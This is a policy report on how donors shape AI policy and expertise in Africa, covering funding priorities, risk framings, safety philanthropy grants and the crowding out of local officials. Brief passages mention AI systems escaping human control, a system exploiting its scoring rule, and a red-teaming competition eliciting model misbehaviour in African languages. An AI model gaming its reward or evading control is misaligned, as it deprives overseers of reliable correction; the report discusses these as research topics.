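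### Where funded programmes fit

AI funding probably matches what people want most closely in education and skills. Donors pay for university laboratories, scholarships and training. Stuff describes a 2026 survey of 1,864 young adults in ten African and South Asian countries, in which nearly 80% expected AI to improve education and learning for them.

*Building Capacity for Artificial Intelligence in Africa* (Aryee, Davies and colleagues, 2025) found a similar demand among students and staff in five African countries. Most expected AI to shape their field within ten years, but students seldom took part in AI activities, scoring 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 4. Respondents wanted internships, industry partnerships and help with costs. The online survey was small, with 156 respondents, about 58% of them in Ghana. The researchers recruited through university networks, so they mostly heard from people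 who already had a reason to care about AI.

Data protection also matches local priorities reasonably well. The World Bank's emphasis on privacy and fraud is close to what South Africans and internet users elsewhere in Africa worry about, even though it looks like an outside priority when it appears as a loan condition. A donor can press for a reform that citizens want even if their government resists it.

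AI health projects match public demand for health care much less closely than the shared label suggests. Among Africans who had recently visited a public clinic or hospital, Afrobarometer found that 79% had encountered long waits, 71% a shortage of medicines or other supplies, and 56% absent staff. Someone who names health as the top priority is more likely to want medicine than a diagnostic app. AI might shorten waits by helping nurses decide whom to treat first, but it cannot supply missing medicine. Funders should not assume that every health project meets the public's demand for health care.

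Creating jobs is one of the AI 10 Billion Initiative's aims, and a popular one. But South Africans are also afraid of losing the jobs they have, and a programme designed to raise productivity could make that more likely for some of them. If the initiative doesn't address that fear, it only partly matches local priorities on jobs.

### Issues that strategies omit

Consultations could reveal problems that surveys don't ask about, because participants can raise their own. At Cambodia's workshop on its readiness assessment, for example, participants asked for laws to protect children online, which was also a concern in South Africa. But a list of requests does not show how many people wanted each one, and people who have never heard of AI are unlikely to attend.

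Consultation can also show that people object to the proposed solution. Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill has raised concerns about censorship and excessive regulation, according to *Outpaced by Its Own Ambition* by CIPESA, an African internet policy organisation. A donor that measured success by whether Kenya passed an AI law would count the bill as progress and overlook these objections.

Labour conditions in data work are the clearest omission. Ugwumba, in *Why ‘Development’ Is the Wrong Regulatory Concept for African AI Governance*, notes that the African Union's continental strategy does not mention content moderators, the conditions of data labellers or psychological harm. He blames the strategy's reliance on "development", a word that can describe the same low-paid job as an opportunity or as exploitation. The AU also lists foreign technology companies as "Development Partners",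 alongside African governments, which makes it awkward to treat them as employers whose contractors might need inspecting.

The omission suits the technology companies that buy this work, some of which help fund AI policy in Africa. But there is no evidence that a funder asked the AU to leave the subject out. African governments also want the jobs, and drafters in a hurry may have assumed that labour law already covered the work. Kenyan workers have turned to the courts and parliament, so workers can seek remedies even when an AI strategy does not mention them.

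An issue left out of data collection tends to stay overlooked. In health, *Shifting patterns and competing explanations for infectious disease priority in global health* compared donors' attention to eight communicable diseases. Diarrhoeal diseases killed by far the most people, but the main database of health aid did not track spending on them separately, so researchers using it to look for underfunded diseases could easily have missed them. A readiness assessment with no question about data workers would make their problems easy to miss in the same way.

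Ugwumba proposes replacing vague promises with testable rules, such as the same minimum wage for outsourced AI workers as for people in equivalent domestic jobs. Just Security adds mandatory mental health care and independent safety audits for companies that label data or moderate content. These rules would work better across the continent than in one country, because companies can easily move, as Meta did to Accra. An AU strategy is therefore a sensible place for them.

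Even continent-wide rules could lead companies to move some work to Asia or Latin America, or to automate it. Data workers may disagree about how much risk of losing work they would accept in exchange for better pay and counselling. A donor could find out fairly cheaply by paying for a survey before it funds more training or inspections.

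## Whose view of AI risk enters national policy

Funders disagree about what could go wrong with AI, so a ministry's idea of the danger may depend partly on who pays for the advice it receives. One funder worries about biased welfare software, another about farmers who never get to use AI, and a third about someone using AI to make a biological weapon.

### What funders fear

UNESCO and the European aid agencies worry mainly about rights, and UNESCO's readiness questionnaire leaves out loss of control over AI. Germany's GIZ commissioned two human rights specialists to write *Safeguarding Democracy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Teo and Bukovska, 2025), a paper on AI as a danger to democracy. Bukovska directs law and policy at ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression.

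Development banks and technology companies worry more that poor countries will miss AI's benefits, and this concern is behind the World Bank's "small AI" programme. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced $50 million to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries, where health workers are scarce. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation made more than $75 million in AI grants in 2025, including money for AI advice to small farmers, according to Devex's *McGovern Foundation's AI grants prioritize institutions over breakthroughs* (2025). It also pays for many of UNESCO's readiness assessments, so one funder can support both views.

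Some philanthropies focus on catastrophic risks, such as AI-assisted weapons or AI systems that escape human control. The biggest by far is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. In a 2025 job advert, *Associate Program Officer, AI Governance & Policy*, Open Philanthropy said its governance grants aim to prepare society for "transformative AI", particularly by reducing global catastrophic risks.

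Many recipients worry about depending on foreign providers. Wanyama notes in *Zimbabwe's National AI Strategy* that Zimbabwe wants to build local data infrastructure instead of storing data abroad. Smart Africa's leaders have warned that over 1,000 African start-ups rely on foreign AI models, according to Digital Watch's *WS #214 AI Readiness in Africa in a Shifting Geopolitical Landscape*. Bômont and Marangio (2026) find in *Africa's Digital Edge* that African governments want more autonomy and a wider choice of suppliers as China, the United States, South Korea and India compete for their markets.

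China also stresses inequality between countries in its official position at the UN. It led a 2024 resolution that urged richer countries to help poorer ones build AI capacity. But the United States led a similar resolution that year. Okolo points out that Chinese investment in data centres could leave African AI running on foreign-controlled infrastructure. Governments may therefore become more dependent on Chinese companies as they try to reduce their dependence on American ones.

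### What African governments emphasise

*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) examines which of these dangers African governments discuss. It draws on 35 speeches, press releases and public statements from 2023 to 2026, covering ten countries and the African Union (AU), and on the AI strategies or policy frameworks of 13 countries and the AU.

Iluobe and Selvan divide AI risks into two kinds. *Proximate* risks come from systems already in use, and include disinformation, surveillance, bias and cybercrime. *Structural* risks are slower or larger, and include the concentration of power in a few companies or states, the weakening of democratic accountability, and advanced AI pursuing goals that conflict with human welfare. Iluobe and Selvan proposed this pairing, drawing on earlier classifications, and they don't rank one kind above the other.

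Iluobe and Selvan read each document in full and coded it by hand. They classified each strategy's tone as enthusiastic, instrumental (AI as a tool that needs managing) or cautious. They also rated the strategy's emphasis on development, its attention to safety, and how specific it was about institutions and monitoring. They sorted governments' public statements into three groups: "Development Champions" mostly promote growth, "Governance Advocates" put more weight on ethics and regulation, and "Strategic Balancers" combine the two.

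Every strategy scored high on development emphasis. So did the statements of every government except Morocco's, which scored medium. Attention to safety varied much more.

| Attention to safety | Strategies | Speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria | Morocco |
| Medium to high | Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, AU | Kenya, South Africa, AU |
| Medium | South Africa | Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda |
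| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia | Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Uganda, Zambia |

When governments discussed safety, they focused on disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and lost jobs. Nigeria's strategy had the most developed method, a formal framework for assessing risks. Iluobe and Selvan found almost no sustained discussion of structural risks in either set of documents.

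#### How far to trust the result

The main finding, that governments stress opportunity, is probably right. Yilma and Wodajo independently reached the same conclusion about African AI policy, and anyone can check it by reading a few of the strategies.

The safety scores are less certain. Iluobe and Selvan don't report whether they scored the documents separately or how often they agreed. They group Ethiopia with countries that focus on adoption in their text, but give its strategy a medium-to-high safety score in their table. They also left out some speeches because of language and translation problems. A high score reflects what a government wrote and does not mean that anyone is managing the risks.

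The claim about structural risks is the hardest to check, because each document got a single safety score covering both kinds of risk. It also seems too broad. Iluobe and Selvan count technological dependence and concentrated power as structural risks, yet they note that Kenya's strategy discusses "data colonialism" and the power of platforms. Ghana's planned language model, GhanaChat, reflects a similar worry. African governments worry about dependence, even if they do little about it. Among the structural risks, only loss of control over advanced AI is close to absent.

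Iluobe and Selvan thank attendees at Effective Altruism Global, a 2026 conference in London, for inspiring some of their thinking. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and many of its members consider catastrophic AI risk a top priority. This connection may help explain why Iluobe and Selvan treat the silence on advanced AI as a failing, but it gives no reason to doubt that the silence exists.

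### Three explanations for the pattern

Poverty, the simplest explanation, does not account for all the scores. A government short of nurses and electricity may reasonably leave AI safety for later, but Rwanda and Ethiopia are among the poorest of the 13 countries and their strategies score medium to high, while Egypt is much richer and scores low. Iluobe and Selvan also object that disinformation and surveillance are already happening, so governments cannot postpone dealing with them.

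Limited capacity better explains which risks ministries choose to address. They can handle privacy and disinformation with existing laws and regulators, and victims can complain to their members of parliament. Nobody in Zambia can bring a minister an example of AI escaping human control, and the country has no law that would stop a Californian company from building a system that could.

A second possibility is that funders who favour adoption have pushed safety aside. An essay in Pan African Review argues that technology companies offer Africans free computing power and training while lobbying against meaningful regulation. Iluobe and Selvan cite research that large technology companies influence which issues governments prioritise. This may be true, but the scores offer little evidence of it. All 13 countries scored high on development emphasis, including Ethiopia, where a state institute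 wrote the policy, so those scores cannot show a difference between funders. Nigeria's strategy, which American companies helped to shape, is tied for the highest safety score.

The third explanation, that funders do support work on risk but only on proximate risks, fits the contents best. UNESCO asks governments about privacy, bias and ethics, and most safety chapters discuss the same topics. But a ministry could easily have arrived at this list without outside help, because these are also the easiest risks to regulate. Some funders also go beyond proximate risks. GIZ's paper, for example, is about harm to democracy, which Iluobe and Selvan classify as a structural risk.

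Nine countries appear in both the set of strategies and the set of speeches. In Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria and Rwanda, the strategy covered safety more than the speeches did, while South Africa showed the reverse. Outside consultants worked on the strategies of Ghana and Rwanda and may have added concerns that ministers did not share. But Ethiopia has the widest gap, and no foreign consultant is known to have drafted its policy. Format could also explain the difference, since a long strategy has room for a chapter on risk and a minister speaking to investors has good reason to leave the subject out.

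### What a comparison of funders would need

The next step is to sort the safety scores by funder. GIZ's FAIR Forward programme is a convenient test case because its partner countries are known.

| | Medium or higher safety score | Low safety score |
|---|---|---|
| FAIR Forward partners | Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, South Africa | None |
| Other countries | Ethiopia, Morocco, Nigeria | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia |

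If German support were unrelated to the scores, all four partners would be among the seven higher-scoring countries only about 5% of the time (35 of the 715 ways to choose four countries from 13).

However, all four partners have English as an official language, while only two of the other nine countries, Nigeria and Zambia, do. Five of these six countries, including all four partners, have a medium or higher score. Four countries picked at random from the six would all score that high a third of the time. The apparent effect of German money could therefore be due to language. Officials who work in English may read the same foreign guides, or the researchers may have found it easier to spot safety content in English.

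A convincing comparison would also need to define each country's main funder by who paid how much for the strategy, before anyone looked at the scores. South Africa's partnership with GIZ does not show that Germany paid for its AI policy, and Kenya had help from several donors at once. Two people who did not know who the funders were would have to score proximate and structural risks separately.

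Even then, Africa has too few countries for a reliable statistical comparison. If 70% of strategies with one kind of funder discussed a certain risk, compared with 40% of the rest, researchers would need about 42 countries in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Africa has fewer than 84 countries, and even fewer strategies. Comparing drafts from before and after a funder arrived would be more useful, as it was in Ghana.

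### African research on AI safety

Britain and Canada have recently begun paying for African work on AI safety. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams et al., 2025) is the best-known product, funded by the two countries through AI4D, which presents the paper as one of its outputs. One of the 25 authors is an employee of IDRC, so one of the funders had some part in writing the paper as well as paying for it.

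Segun and colleagues take their three categories of risk (malicious use, malfunction and systemic risks) from an outside source, the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that grew out of the Bletchley summit. They also accept that AI safety includes existential risks.

Most of the examples in the categories are local. Malicious use covers police facial recognition in Uganda, altered audio clips in Kenya's 2022 election, and deepfakes and AI-generated hate speech during Ethiopia's Tigray war. An added risk is "external influence", meaning that American and Chinese companies could undermine African control over AI. The examples given are Huawei's plan to invest $430 million in African data centres and Microsoft's growing role in cloud services. British and Canadian aid is another external influence on African AI policy, though a much smaller one commercially.

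Segun and colleagues report that only 26.8% of the African states measured had done anything concrete about the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. Their first recommendation is to protect the human rights of the people most vulnerable to AI's social and economic harms. They also call for an African AI safety institute, public education, an annual AU forum, and an early warning system that tests AI in at least 25 African languages.

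The proposed institute resembles those that Britain and other rich countries created after the Bletchley summit, but Africans had their own reasons for wanting one. Timcke argued in *Towards Tech Self-Determination* (2024) that imported technical standards act as a "shadow regulation" over which Africans have little control. He presented an institute as a way to regain some of that control. He later became one of Segun's co-authors.

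#### Testing for catastrophes in Africa

*Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) starts much closer to the concerns of safety philanthropies. It covers *frontier AI* (the most capable general-purpose systems) and tests for dangerous behaviour before companies release these systems. Britain and Canada supported the contribution of one author, Jonathan Shock of the University of Cape Town.

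Anthropic and OpenAI define catastrophic or severe harm partly as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Ireri and colleagues show why this threshold makes little sense for a small economy. A loss of $200 billion would be about 6% of Britain's annual output but more than 150% of Kenya's roughly $130 billion. Ireri and colleagues would lower the economic threshold to 5% of a country's GDP, or about $6.5 billion for Kenya and $40 million for São Tomé and Príncipe. They keep a separate threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

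A risk can be divided into a *hazard* (the source of danger), a *vulnerability* (a weakness that lets it cause harm) and *exposure* (where the two meet). For example, the World Health Organization's malaria eradication campaign of the 1950s and 1960s used much the same approach everywhere. It succeeded in many regions but failed in Africa, where mosquitoes were only part of the problem and public health systems were weak.

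The same AI error can do more damage in one place than in another. Only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. A safety plan that relies on a doctor noticing and overriding the AI's mistake could fail during a power cut or a lost connection. Tests in a well-staffed American hospital might never reveal this weakness.

Ireri and colleagues conclude that Africa does not have its own form of *misalignment*, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Developers everywhere use similar training methods, and a system that has learned to exploit its scoring rule will do so in Lagos as well as London. The fault may appear sooner in Africa, because conditions there differ more from the system's training data. This conclusion makes the research more credible, since finding a uniquely African danger would have been convenient for them.

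Both research teams have therefore borrowed outside concepts without simply repeating an outside agenda. For example, no funder had an obvious reason to request the 5% threshold, which is a demand on American companies.

Borrowing still has a drawback. Ireri and colleagues count a harm as severe only if it comes suddenly and would not have happened without frontier AI. They would treat 1,000 deaths spread over a decade as a social impact that needs a different method. The trauma of Kenyan data workers would fall outside their definition. This limit is reasonable for one research project, but a funder that used the definition to choose all its AI grants would miss the harms that Kenyans have already taken to court.

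### What safety philanthropies have spent

The known grants are small. Open Philanthropy gave $294,000 to Cecil Abungu, one of the two lead authors on the evaluation paper, for a fellowship on effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority. The fellowship was for students and recent graduates from English-speaking Africa. Abungu's ILINA Program also trains African graduates to study existential risk from AI. Manifund's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, a donation appeal, proposes a stipend of $12,000 for each fellow.

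AI Safety South Africa, a non-profit in Cape Town, has received $117,000 from Open Philanthropy for its general costs, according to Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*. It also won $134,000 from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body. Its three-month research fellowship raised $30,000 from a fund for AI safety projects, and the Cooperative AI Foundation has conditionally promised the fellowship $100,000.

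These philanthropic grants total $441,000, excluding the British government's money and the conditional promise. In March 2025, Open Philanthropy gave almost four times as much, about $1.65 million, in a single grant to a London research centre (Open Philanthropy, *London Initiative for Safe AI*, 2025). Its technical safety team expected to give away more than $130 million that year (Open Philanthropy, *Technical AI Safety Grantmaker*, 2025). The African total is incomplete, but it would have to be many times larger to close the gap.

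Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Argentina* describes another grant from the same foundation, for AI safety scholarships at the University of Buenos Aires. The grant was also meant to train researchers and had no stated aim of changing Argentine law.

No national AI strategy or law appears to have come from any of this money. The closest thing to a policy result is advice. *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) recommends that the Africa AI Council set up a temporary working group on AI safety. *The AI safety conversation is missing 1.4 billion people* describes its author using a role at the UN's telecommunications agency to raise catastrophic risk in policy talks, with "almost no funding".

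The grants could still matter more than their size suggests, because so few people work in the field. The Cape Town fellowship's stated goals include shaping Africa's AI safety research agenda and informing the work of the AI4D-funded safety hub. Shock helps to lead that hub and directs the university initiative that hosts the fellowship. If African governments later turn to the hub for advice, some of the ideas they hear may come from research that philanthropies supported. So far, though, almost no evidence supports the charge that safety philanthropies have captured African AI policy, since national strategies hardly mention their main concern.

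### The dispute over imported concerns

Critics more often worry about the international agenda than about particular grants. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, distinguishes *model risks*, which come from what an AI system can do, from *deployment risks*, which depend on who uses it and where. For example, a credit-scoring system may shut informal workers out of loans, or a welfare system may offer no way to appeal its decisions. Medical translation software has turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides". A model could cause all of these harms even if it passed every test of whether it would help someone make weapons.

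Orembo serves on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy, so her view could directly influence a national document. She accepts that fears about weapons and loss of control are legitimate, but objects that international safety work measures these risks carefully and largely ignores others. She also points out that safety rules often rely on working courts, reliable electricity and a strong press. For example, a company's public report on its AI risks can achieve little in a country where nobody has the power to act on it.

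Others go further and want to redefine safety. Research ICT Africa's *Rewriting the rules for an era of Just AI* (2026) proposes judging AI systems by how fair they are to the people they affect and how much control those people have over them, and giving communities legal authority to suspend harmful systems. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which is about anti-Black racism but not Africa specifically, reports that AI safety research does not try to address racial harm. At a 2025 webinar described in University of Cape Town EthicsLab's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025), Segun also resisted limiting safety to narrow technical questions.

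These critics have a good case that frontier AI takes officials' attention from other problems, since a month spent preparing for a summit cannot be spent on the welfare system. Okolo warns that international declarations could put quiet pressure on African governments to build their policies around the priorities of Western companies and funders. But she also thinks the global debate on AI safety has helped Africans focus on managing risk.

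A risk can be important even if a foreigner raised it. If AI helped someone release a dangerous virus, the virus would spread beyond the countries whose philanthropists had worried about it, and it would probably do more harm where hospitals were weakest. Wiaterek and colleagues expect the effects of advanced AI to be disproportionately severe in Africa for this kind of reason. Structural risks can be local concerns too. Africans have complained for years, without prompting from effective altruists, about dependence on foreign technology.

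A ministry has to decide where an hour of work would prevent the most harm, which depends on both the size of each risk and how much the work would reduce it. Suppose Kenya faces a 1% chance each year of an AI disaster costing $6.5 billion, for an average loss of $65 million a year, and loses $50 million a year to online scams. With the same amount of work, an official could reduce the chance of disaster by a tenth, saving $6.5 million a year on average, or reduce scam losses by a fifth, saving $10 million. She should work on scams, even though the disaster is the larger risk.

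These figures are invented, apart from the $6.5 billion, and a small change in them reverses the answer. If Kenya could reduce the chance of disaster by a fifth by working with other countries, the saving would be $13 million. The average also understates the case for preventing a loss so large that the country might never recover. So the argument is mostly about what a lower-capacity state can achieve, and there is very little evidence on this.

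Some measures would help with both kinds of risk. A government that buys AI could require the supplier to test it in local languages, report serious failures and provide a way to switch it off. Local-language tests are useful because safeguards that work in English may fail in languages that developers neglect. In a competition supported by GSMA, the mobile phone industry's association, 320 people tried to make AI models misbehave. The competition produced 4,216 verified tests across African languages and mixtures of languages, according to GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*. Similar tests could check whether a model gives bad medical advice or helps someone make a weapon.

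Running such tests independently is expensive. Ireri and colleagues estimate that the computers needed to run the largest open models cost $40,000 to $300,000 or more, even second-hand. They suggest applying for computing grants from companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This advice is practical, but following it would leave African evaluators relying on the companies whose products they test.

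Orembo would prefer a regional institute under the African Union, which could share scarce specialists among 54 countries. Kenya already participates in the international network of AI safety institutes, and a regional body could give other African governments access to the same discussions. The institute would probably need donor money at first, so it would help if its founders published their list of priority tests before approaching a funder. Everyone could then see how the list changed afterwards.

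## What donor money does to local expertise

A regional AI safety institute would need staff, and most Africans qualified to run one already have jobs. Africa would gain expertise if the institute recruited them from universities in Europe or America, but hiring them from the ministries it was meant to advise could make those ministries worse at governing AI. In a small field, even one donor-funded hire can cause this kind of *crowding out*, in which outside provision reduces what local people or institutions would otherwise supply.

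Donors can also create expertise by paying for laboratories, fellowships and research posts that no local institution would have funded. The best evidence on both effects comes from health and aid in general, so it applies to AI policy only by analogy.

### Why donors hire officials

Donors often pay far more than governments do. *The Unintended Consequences of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Services in Uganda* (Deserranno, Nansamba and Qian, 2020) collects examples from earlier research. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, a new civil servant earned about $78 a month, while low-skilled UN staff such as cleaners earned $1,164. A financial assistant there could earn $87 from the government or $709 from a European non-governmental organisation (NGO). Ashraf Ghani, Afghanistan's finance minister and later its president, complained that aid organisations had taken his best people within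 six months. He put their offers at forty to a hundred times what he could pay.

For similar work, the UN paid about forty times as much as the government in the Congo and twice as much in Timor-Leste. Both are extreme cases from countries damaged by war. The pay gap for AI policy staff in Nairobi or Accra is probably closer to the one in Timor-Leste, though nobody seems to have published a comparison.

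A donor may hire officials away from a ministry even if it wants the government to succeed. In Knack and Rahman's model, from *Donor Fragmentation and Bureaucratic Quality in Aid Recipients*, a donor that hires an official gets a better-run project but weakens the ministry. This makes other projects in the country harder to run, but the donor is affected by this only in proportion to its share of those projects.

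Suppose hiring an analyst away from a ministry is worth $50,000 to a donor but does $120,000 of damage, spread evenly across all the aid projects in the country. A donor with 60% of the projects would suffer $72,000 of the damage, so it would leave her in the ministry. A donor with 10% would suffer only $12,000, so it would hire her. If ten donors of that size each hire an analyst, each gains $50,000 but loses $12,000 from each of the ten hires, or $120,000 in total, so all ten would have been better off if none had hired anyone.

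Knack and Rahman's model therefore predicts more hiring where aid is *fragmented*, with many donors each providing a small share. A common measure of fragmentation is the chance that two randomly chosen dollars of aid came from different donors, which is 0 with one donor and 0.9 with ten donors giving equal amounts. Knack and Rahman found that aid recipients' scores on an index of bureaucratic quality tended to decline between 1982 and 2001 where aid was more fragmented.

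This is a correlation, and causation could partly run the other way, because many donors arrive at once when a state is collapsing. Later research also finds less harm. In *Aid fragmentation and aid effectiveness*, Dreher, Gehring and Michaelowa report few harmful effects on growth, school enrolment or the quality of the bureaucracy, except in countries without adequate administrative capacity. That exception is very important for AI policy in lower-capacity states, which fit it almost by definition.

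### A field experiment in Uganda

Deserranno and colleagues provide much stronger evidence that a donor-funded organisation can weaken a government service. In 2009 Uganda's government recruited village volunteers to visit homes with pregnant women or young children and provide health advice and basic medicines. It could not find and keep a volunteer everywhere, and about a year later only around half of the villages in the study had a government health worker. A large foreign NGO then began offering similar visits in a random selection of very poor communities.

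The NGO's workers earned commission on sales of products such as soap and fortified oil. The villages it entered were chosen at random, so Deserranno and colleagues could attribute differences between villages with and without the NGO to its arrival.

| Village before the NGO arrived | Whom the NGO hired | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Had a government health worker | That worker, in about half of these villages | Care and infant mortality got worse |
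| Had a government health worker | Someone else, in the other half | Health improved |
| Had no government health worker | A new worker | Care and health improved, but more village schools closed and attendance fell |

In villages that already had a government worker, the government lost one worker for every two the NGO hired. The total number of workers still rose, but fewer households received care overall. Deserranno and colleagues suggest that higher pay attracted the workers who cared most about money, and that commissions drew their effort away from health visits. The school closures suggest that the NGO sometimes gave part-time work to the teacher, who might be the only other skilled person in the village.

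The NGO did not choose whom to hire at random, so the comparison between the first two rows is weaker than the rest of the study. Villages where it hired the government's worker may have differed in other ways, and Deserranno and colleagues call this part of their analysis descriptive. The published version, *The Impact of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Capacity* (2025), identifies the supply of skilled people as the likely difference. The NGO often hired the government's worker where skilled people were scarce, but where they were more plentiful it hired a second person and added to what the government provided.

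### How far the results apply to AI policy

The finding about scarcity probably applies to AI governance too. If a ministry has two lawyers who understand AI and a donor hires one, the ministry cannot easily replace that lawyer. Universities probably face an effect like the one on schools. Aryee and colleagues note that African universities lack specialised AI teaching staff, so a donor that hires a lecturer to write policy may leave a course without a teacher.

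Other parts of the Ugandan result are harder to apply. The government's health workers were unpaid, so almost any wage could attract them, while an official has a salary and perhaps a pension. AI specialists also have more alternatives than village health workers. If a lawyer takes a donor-funded post in Accra instead of joining a bank or moving to London, she is still available to her government. She may have more influence from outside the ministry, if ministers trust her and she no longer spends her days on routine correspondence.

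Whether a country gains expertise from donor-funded jobs depends on what the people hired would have done otherwise. Funders could collect useful evidence on this at little cost by asking grantees to record each new employee's previous job and, when people leave, their next one. Funders would have reason to worry if half of a policy centre's staff came from ministries, but not if most came from foreign universities.

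### Officials' time

Donors can take up the time of a ministry's experts without hiring any of them, because each donor has its own forms, deadlines and visiting missions. The average aid recipient dealt with 12 official donors, including multilateral bodies, in 1995 and 30 by 2013.

Suppose the official in charge of AI policy works with six donors. Each donor sends two missions a year, which take up two days each, and wants a quarterly report that takes two days to write. That is 12 days per donor and 72 days for all six, or about a third of her working year. If the donors agreed on joint missions and a single quarterly report, she would get 60 of those days back.

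Joint funding already saves some of this effort. In Senegal, the EU, France and Germany together finance a project that supports the national AI strategy, according to *Defining an alternative path for AI governance in the Global South* (2026) from AFD, France's development agency. Senegal's officials can deal with the funders through one project, though they may still have to satisfy all three.

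When a foreign consultant writes a strategy, much of what she learns about the country leaves with her. GIZ's *From Policy to Practice* describes a different approach, in which data protection authorities from seven countries spent five days in Nairobi learning from one another. The African Union's development agency initiated the meeting, and Kenya's data protection office helped to organise it. Though the meeting was short, the participants went back to jobs in which they could use what they had learned.

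### Universities and commissioned research

The Ugandan scholar Mahmood Mamdani made the best-known argument about how donors affect African universities in a 2011 lecture, *The Importance of Research in a University*. He had recently become director of Makerere University's institute of social research, where he thought a culture of consultancy had taken over. Consultants answer questions chosen by their clients. Mamdani argued that choosing the question is the more important part of research, and that academics who live on commissions lose the habit of doing so. African scholars then collect data for theories developed elsewhere. His remedy was to train researchers at home, through a doctoral programme with demanding coursework.

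Mamdani argues from experience and did not measure how common the problem was. Others have made similar complaints. Deserranno and colleagues quote a claim in a 2006 *Lancet* article that most university professors spent much of their time consulting for international NGOs instead of teaching. However, universities paid so badly that some of those professors might have left altogether without the consulting work.

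Mamdani's argument seems to apply to AI policy at least as well as to the subjects he had in mind. Companies and aid agencies want reports on AI quickly, few academics can write them, and a 60-page landscape study pays better than a doctoral seminar. Commissions can give young researchers their first experience of policy work, but they do damage when they leave nobody time for questions that no client would pay for, such as whether a country needs an AI strategy at all.

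### The Global Center on AI Governance

The Global Center on AI Governance, based in South Africa, shows how much expertise donors can build in a short time. In its first year it published more than 50 pieces of work and took part in over 70 events, according to its *Annual Report 2024*. Its index of responsible AI relied on more than 140 national researchers and 11 regional hubs, many of them in countries that such indices usually omit. Probably no one but donors would have paid for this network.

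#### Where the money comes from

The centre names eight funders: IDRC, the Canadian government, Britain's FCDO, the Gates Foundation, the Atlantic Council, Meta, GIZ and the University of Cape Town. Only the university is South African. The annual report has no financial section, so outsiders cannot tell how much each funder gave. Canada and Britain probably matter most, because the centre's two main projects, the index and an observatory on responsible AI in Africa, are part of their AI4D programme.

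A list of eight funders may suggest more independence than the centre has. Three of them are the Canadian and British bodies behind AI4D. If the other five each paid for a single report and AI4D paid most of the salaries, the centre would depend on AI4D almost as much as if AI4D were its only funder. A half-page table could show each funder's share and whether the money was restricted to a project.

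#### Who chooses the questions

Some of the centre's funders choose its subjects. The Atlantic Council commissioned a report on technology policy and democracy in five African countries. Meta commissioned a study of AI across the continent, which led to three policy briefs, two of them on open-source AI. At the time, Meta was the best-known company giving away large models for others to download and adapt.

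African developers have their own reasons to care about open models, which they can adapt to local languages without paying a foreign company for access. The centre has also published work that would not necessarily please Meta. In February 2025 one of its researchers, Samuel Segun, published an article on the security risks of open-source models. The centre has also written about labour protections in the AI industry, which African strategies tend to leave out. The evidence is therefore more consistent with funding influencing which subjects get attention than with it controlling the conclusions. That influence still matters, because a researcher writing a third brief on open-source AI has less time to write a first one on facial recognition.

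#### What the experts do for governments

Governments use the centre's staff directly. Fola Adeleke, its executive director, joined the committee that developed Nigeria's AI strategy. He and two colleagues sat on the working group for South Africa's strategy, and Rachel Adams, the chief executive, co-led the drafting of the African Union's. Adeleke and Adams also hold university posts. Donor money has helped keep them available for this work, but the expertise remains outside the ministries, which may have to call on the centre again for the next problem.

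There are so few experts that they can end up checking their own work. The annual report cites the index's appearance in nine UNESCO readiness assessments as evidence of its influence, but UNESCO had appointed the centre to lead the assessments in all nine countries. The index may well have been the best source of data, but its use in these cases is little evidence of what other experts think of it.

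Training more people would help. The centre ran a 12-week course with the University of Cape Town for 20 participants, and a one-week course with the University of Pretoria for 50 people from 20 countries, including officials and data protection commissioners. It has also trained policy analysts at Nigeria's technology agency and Canadian diplomats in Kenya, so some of the expertise goes back to a funder. Counting how many of the officials still work on AI in government three years later would measure capacity better than these attendance figures do.

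### Laboratories and fellowships

University laboratories may be donors' clearest contribution to local expertise, since few African governments would have paid for them. According to TechCabal, Chika Yinka-Banjo heads an AI and robotics laboratory at the University of Lagos that was set up with IDRC's support. One of its projects is building learning assistants for Nigerian students. At the University of Pretoria, another IDRC-supported group studies how intellectual property law could encourage AI that serves Africans. Neither group mainly advises on policy, but ministries can now ask local experts whether a supplier's claims are plausible.

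It is less clear whether these gains will last. Aryee and colleagues, several of whom work at a Ghanaian university that hosts an AI4D laboratory, write that initiatives such as AI4D are often hard to scale and sustain. Unstable funding makes it hard for universities to keep applied projects going.

Fellowships can spread the benefits more widely. Lawyers Hub's *Bridging the Gap* (2026) reports that the Nairobi policy organisation worked with 97 fellows across all 54 African states to research its latest AI governance index. Having one person who has read all of its digital laws adds meaningfully to a small state's expertise, whatever the quality of the index.

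Large training schemes may also move people out of public service. TechCabal reports that Japan promised to train 30,000 African AI experts in three years, through a programme designed to let graduates move between African start-ups and Japanese companies. This could be excellent for the graduates, but it would do less for ministries, which would have to compete with those start-ups and companies to hire them.

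### What survived the end of USAID

In January 2025 the United States froze most of its foreign aid. By March it had cancelled more than 80% of the programmes run by its aid agency, USAID, and in July it moved what remained into the State Department. Many projects lost funding for reasons that had little to do with how well they worked, so the closure is an unusually good test of what lasts when a funder leaves.

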